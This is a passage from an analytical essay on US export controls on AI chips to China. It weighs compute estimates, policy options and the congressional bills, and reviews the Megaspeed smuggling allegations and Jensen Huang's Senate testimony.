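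The forecasts that proved too low were mostly about the best models' abilities and revenue. Todd found that forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output so far, which is a reason to doubt that a lead in AI quickly becomes power over other countries. His comparisons also don't measure how far behind China is. Faster progress therefore strengthens Patel's case for denying compute now, but less than it would if the evidence also showed that China could not catch up.

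## Should the chip controls be kept?

In the subtitle of his April post, Smith asked whether the chip controls should be kept. Deciding who won the debate could not answer that question, because an executive can argue badly for a good policy. The rules in force that month were already a compromise, under which Washington refused to license Blackwell chips for China but would license limited numbers of H200s. Someone who wants to "keep the controls" might mean this compromise or the stricter rules it replaced in January.

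### How much compute is at stake?

In January, Smith quoted estimates from the Institute for Progress comparing how much AI compute the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much as China. If China could buy as many H200s as it wanted, the United States would gain 1.2 to 6.7 times as much.

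The first range depends on which of Blackwell's speeds is counted. Chips do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers, and Blackwell has circuits for 4-bit numbers, which the H200 lacks. America's new compute is 49 times China's at Blackwell's 4-bit speed and 21 times at its 8-bit speed. The higher figure is fair only for work that still gives good results with 4-bit numbers. Running a finished model often does, but developers have mostly trained models with longer numbers.

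The second range also depends on Chinese demand. America would keep a 6.7-times advantage if China bought relatively few H200s and American companies used 4-bit arithmetic widely, but only a 1.2-times advantage if Chinese demand were enormous and 4-bit arithmetic stayed uncommon.

Epoch's production forecasts give a rough idea of how many chips these outcomes would take. Epoch expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, and Huawei the equivalent of 880,000. The table counts each H200 as one H100 and subtracts China's purchases from Nvidia's total to show how many chips are left for everyone else.

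| H200s sold to China in 2026 | Nvidia's remaining output compared with China's new compute |
|---|---|
| None | 26 times |
| 200,000 (about the most Beijing was reportedly ready to approve in July) | 21 times |
| 600,000 (the number waiting in Hong Kong in early November) | 15 times |
| 3 million (the Council on Foreign Relations' example) | 5 times |
| 10 million | 1.2 times |

This check is rough because it leaves out every chipmaker except Nvidia and Huawei, and Nvidia sells to many countries besides the United States. But ten million H200s is far more than the 5.9 million AI chips of all kinds that Epoch expects Nvidia to make this year. The Institute used its own production estimates, which may have been lower than Epoch's, but its lowest figure still looks like an extreme case.

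Smaller sales would leave America far ahead but still help China a great deal. The Institute expected that Chinese labs could use H200s to build supercomputers about as capable as the best American ones, though training on them would cost roughly 50% more.

### Keeping or tightening the controls

Smith, Wildeford and Bearman want to keep the controls or make them stricter, and Smith's January article opposed even the H200 sales. Their policy would preserve most of the American advantage in new compute. The policy works only if China can neither make the missing chips nor get them some other way. Epoch's forecasts support the first condition until at least 2028, but the second is much more doubtful.

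The direct cost falls on Nvidia, which earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in its latest quarter. The Internet Governance Project, a Georgia Tech research group that took Huang's side in May, argues that the wider cost is much larger. It cites Federal Reserve economists who estimate that export controls since 2010 have cut the market value of the targeted Chinese companies by $18 billion and that of affected American companies by $158 billion, or about $1 billion each. The American companies' revenue fell by 8.9% on average and their workforces by 7.3%.

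These figures cover export controls of every kind since 2010, so they cannot show what the AI chip controls alone cost. They also leave out Huawei, the most important Chinese target, because it is not publicly traded. The controls are meant to limit what China can do with AI, so they could be worthwhile even if American shareholders lose more than Chinese ones.

### Selling some chips

Mowshowitz's compromise would let Nvidia discuss selling surplus chips to China once Western buyers had all they wanted. America would lose no compute, Nvidia would earn some extra money, and a few more Chinese developers would stay on CUDA. But China's compute would still grow, and Nvidia would have no surplus to sell while chips are scarce.

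It is hard to tell when Western demand has been met, because some Western company would almost always buy more chips if they were cheaper. Nvidia could also create a surplus on purpose by using factories that could have made Blackwells to make chips that only China would want. A workable rule would therefore have to cover factory capacity as well as finished chips, as the January rule does.

Huang would sell more chips to China. In April he said that America should have the best chips first, but he never specified which chips China should get. He repeated the principle to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), writing that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He also wrote that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, but he still did not specify what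 China should be allowed to buy.

That omission matters because every chip eventually becomes an older one, and Huang's principle doesn't settle whether China could buy it then. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell, and Blackwell will be a generation behind once Nvidia's customers have Rubin. If the rule allowed sales of chips one generation behind, China could buy better chips each time Nvidia released a new generation. The January rule instead sets fixed limits on performance and memory bandwidth, so the chips China can buy will fall further behind each year unless Commerce raises the limits.

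His plan would work if sales kept Chinese developers on CUDA and took business from Huawei. The first is plausible, but the second requires Beijing to allow the sales, which it mostly didn't in 2026. The plan also requires exporters to know who their customers are and what happens to the chips after they are sold.

### Equipment first

Schneider thinks the argument over chip sales distracts from a more important policy, limiting China's chip production. In ChinaTalk, he wrote that Washington can influence both how many chips China buys and how many it makes, but that the Trump administration had done almost nothing about production. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 hinted at controls on the parts inside chipmaking machines. The administration also introduced an "Affiliates Rule", which extended existing restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms, but withdrew it after China retaliated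 by restricting rare earths, metals that many industries depend on.

He supports the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would apply equipment controls to all of China instead of to named companies. It would also cover servicing for machines that Chinese factories already have. Those machines need spare parts and skilled engineers, so limiting servicing could reduce China's output much sooner than limiting new sales.

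Schneider also said that only Nvidia and AMD gain from selling AI chips to China, and that in the West only the toolmakers gain from selling it chipmaking equipment. The toolmakers would bear most of the cost of his policy, and one of them, ASML, expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China.

China could restrict rare earths again, but Schneider thinks it would be less likely to do so in response to a law than to a presidential order. Trump could tell Xi that Congress had left him no choice. This might work once, though China could also retaliate against the United States whichever branch of government was responsible.

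The policy depends on allied governments cooperating and Chinese toolmakers staying behind. According to the Internet Governance Project, China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record $51.1 billion, almost five times the level of a decade earlier, while the American share fell from 23% to 9%. Most of the growth came from Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore. The project also reports that Chinese toolmakers supplied 35% of their home market in 2025, up from 25% in 2024 and less than 15% before the controls. They supply about 40% of the equipment used in China for etching and for laying down thin films, two of the main steps in making a chip.

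The Project treats all this as proof that controls backfire. But the import figures support Schneider just as well. They show foreign suppliers selling equipment while American ones lose their share, and the MATCH Act is meant to close that gap. The rise of Chinese toolmakers is a better argument against him. Since December 2025, Chinese factories that want approval for new capacity have had to buy at least half of their equipment at home, so foreign suppliers would be losing sales there even without tighter controls. This argument is weaker for lithography than for etching, because China still has no working replacement for ASML's best lithography machines.

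Equipment controls also cannot replace chip controls, because they limit only the chips China makes. If China could buy millions of H200s, it would have less need to make its own.

### Relying less on hardware

Two weeks after the interview, the British think tank Chatham House criticized both American policies in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). It argues that chips are no longer a permanent bottleneck for AI, because smuggling is widespread and better algorithms reduce the need for hardware, and that a country's success increasingly depends on how quickly its people and companies put AI to use. It also blames Washington for changing its rules so often that allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot plan.

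Chatham House would keep export controls but add other layers, and coordinate them with allies:

- limits on the compute available for training powerful models;
- rules on who may use a model, for what requests and on what scale;
- identity checks on customers who reach the most advanced systems through the cloud.

The identity checks would address a gap, because a Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips from an owner abroad without importing any. The Internet Governance Project, citing Reuters, reports that ByteDance was working with a Malaysian company, Aolani Cloud, on about 500 Blackwell systems containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Because a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, the systems would give ByteDance about as much compute as Huawei's whole campus at Horinger.

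Controls at the other layers would do less to restrain China. Rules on using a model work only if somebody controls access to it, and Chinese laboratories release many of their models for anyone to download. A limit on training compute would need either Beijing's agreement or export controls to keep the chips out of China. Chatham House's example of DeepSeek shows that clever engineering can produce a very good model on a small budget. But DeepSeek might still have done better with more chips, and Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

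The Internet Governance Project goes further and calls the controls "unilateral disarmament". It rejects the idea of a race to superintelligence and doubts that a lead of six or nine months in chips would decide a war. It points to Iran, where American superiority in chips, aircraft and intelligence neither made the government surrender nor kept the Strait of Hormuz open. It also relies on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that national power depends more on using a technology throughout the economy than on inventing it first.

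Ding's argument is a weak reason to sell chips to China. If widespread use of AI makes a country powerful, China would gain a great deal from more Nvidia chips, because running AI throughout an economy takes an enormous amount of inference compute. The ByteDance project is also weak evidence against the controls. The Project lists it among the ways China offsets them, but a company that spends billions renting Nvidia chips abroad evidently has no good substitute at home.

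Congress can combine several of these policies, but the evidence is better for some than for others. The strongest case is for the ban on Blackwell. Blackwell chips would add far more compute than the same number of H200s, and Chinese developers can keep using CUDA on weaker Nvidia chips. The arguments over H200 sales are more evenly balanced. Selling a few hundred thousand would leave America with a large lead, but the benefit to America would also be small unless Beijing let them displace Huawei's chips.

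### What Congress has done since April

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved several export control bills in the week after the interview. In July, three bipartisan bills were due to go into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. China's embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

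Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, and he gave it on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that this was the first time he had signalled support. The measures were not yet law, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three in the defense bill and might publish the final text within days.

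| Bill | Main provisions | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. | A president could no longer approve Blackwell sales alone. |
| Chip Security Act | Tells Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. | Checks would continue after delivery. |
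| MATCH Act | Restricts the sale and servicing of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's equipment in China. Gives allies 150 days to align their own controls. | Equipment controls would cover the whole country and foreign suppliers. |

The AI Overwatch Act would let H200 sales continue. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, says it would write Trump's existing policy into law, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Before approving a licence for a less advanced chip, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity or let unauthorised people use the chips remotely, and it could not give blanket approvals. The bill is much closer to the compromise in force in April than to the ban on H200s that Smith wanted.

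An 18-month ban starting in early 2027 would end in mid-2028. That would cover much of the "critical window" that worries Wildeford, but Epoch expects Huawei to be far behind Nvidia even then. So Congress would probably face the same decision again while China was still short of compute.

Negotiators weakened the MATCH Act before December. An earlier version would have banned ASML and others from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current one lets them apply for American permission. The bill's effect will depend on how often the Commerce Department grants that permission. The Internet Governance Project attributes Congress's enthusiasm to lobbying, citing a Reuters report that Micron, the largest American memory maker, was a driving force behind the bill. Micron would benefit if Chinese memory makers such as CXMT could not expand, so the equipment controls, like chip sales, have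 supporters with a financial interest.

Nvidia lobbied too, and in 2025, with White House support, it got an earlier Banks bill removed from the defence package. That bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the bill and that Huang now claimed to favour it. Huang said he did not recall the comment. Still, the bill's main idea is very close to the second principle in his written statement, and Commerce had already put much of it into the January rule.

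The Commerce Department did less than Congress for most of this period. It kept the January rule as the basis for H200 licences, then issued new export rules on 16 November.

### Smuggling and Megaspeed

The Senate hearing was mainly about chips that had reached China without a licence. Huang told Scott that he "regretfully" believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as something he now believes. Huang said the supply chain is complicated because Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who combine them with other companies' parts. He also had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions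 on chip scandal*.

Smuggling is evidence for both sides of the April argument. People do not take legal risks to get something their country already has plenty of, so smuggling also counts against Huang's claim that China has enough compute. But it supports Chatham House's complaint that chips get past the controls. The Institute for Progress assumed no smuggling when it calculated its 21-to-49-fold advantage, so the true figure must be lower. How much lower depends on how many chips are smuggled, and nobody at the hearing gave a reliable estimate.

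Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia chips and allegedly helped divert restricted chips to China. *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO* (Dotson, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, was involved in more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chip sales connected with China. US officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang had an affair with her that, by his account, ended in late 2025 or early 2026, before the interview with Patel.

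He denies the allegations related to exports. In his Senate statement, he wrote that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips, never gave Alice Huang confidential information, and did not think she was a spy. He also wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. That last claim depends on what Nvidia thought, so it could be true even if Megaspeed did send chips to China.

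The government has been investigating Megaspeed, but it is unclear how thoroughly. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling. "Not that I recall," he said, adding that to his knowledge no law enforcement body had asked him to preserve or hand over records. Warren contrasted this with Trump's assurance that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct. During the hearing, Trump posted that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be left to continue working if it found nothing important.

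Congress is conducting its own inquiries. House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December and Nvidia's general counsel the next day. Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve all relevant records. The Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the controls, in case he fails to appear on 17 December.

If the allegations about Megaspeed are true, they weaken Huang's policy more than they weaken his arguments about compute or CUDA. Selling older chips under licence relies heavily on the exporter to vet its buyers. An exporter that failed to notice a large customer diverting chips, or chose not to look, would be a poor choice for that job. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member wants the government to enforce a Biden-era rule requiring chipmakers to check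 their customers properly.

Nvidia has started to do more about compliance itself. It has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. On 30 November, it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its AI chips must install Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors for government audits. The software would do some of what the Chip Security Act requires. Tracking can show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but not that someone in China is remotely using a chip in Malaysia.

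### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on 12 November, two days after The Information's report. Reuters wrote that his departure could have far-reaching consequences for chip export policy, because he had pushed to keep access to China and was close to Trump. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that consensus was growing on limiting chip exports.

Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him on 23 November. It said it had received input from "senior levels of United States government" and was confident he posed no risk to national security. A committee of independent directors is still investigating whether foreign intelligence targeted him. The board set up a permanent committee on national security and export controls.

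Congress remained uneasy after his return. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*, published the next day, reported that many Republicans, possibly enough to override a veto, were signalling support for tighter controls. Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the Megaspeed controversy "just the tip of the iceberg".

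The scandal probably helped the three bills, although they were already heading for the defence package in July. It gave lawmakers a reason to distrust Huang, but little new evidence about whether his policy would help America. Warren said at the hearing that Huang had repeatedly lied to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If she can prove it, listeners should give less weight to what he told Patel, except on matters they can check without him, such as Huawei's production and Beijing's import limits.

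Huang conceded one of his critics' points when he told the committee that he had concentrated on building the company and "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". Schneider had said much the same in the spring, when he called national security Huang's "willful blind spot", although Huang did not accept that it was wilful.

Mowshowitz and Thompson wrote about Huang again in November. Mowshowitz accused him of bad faith, and Thompson made a forecast about his power in Washington. Both claims are about Huang himself, so a reader can accept them and still think that selling H200s is the better policy.
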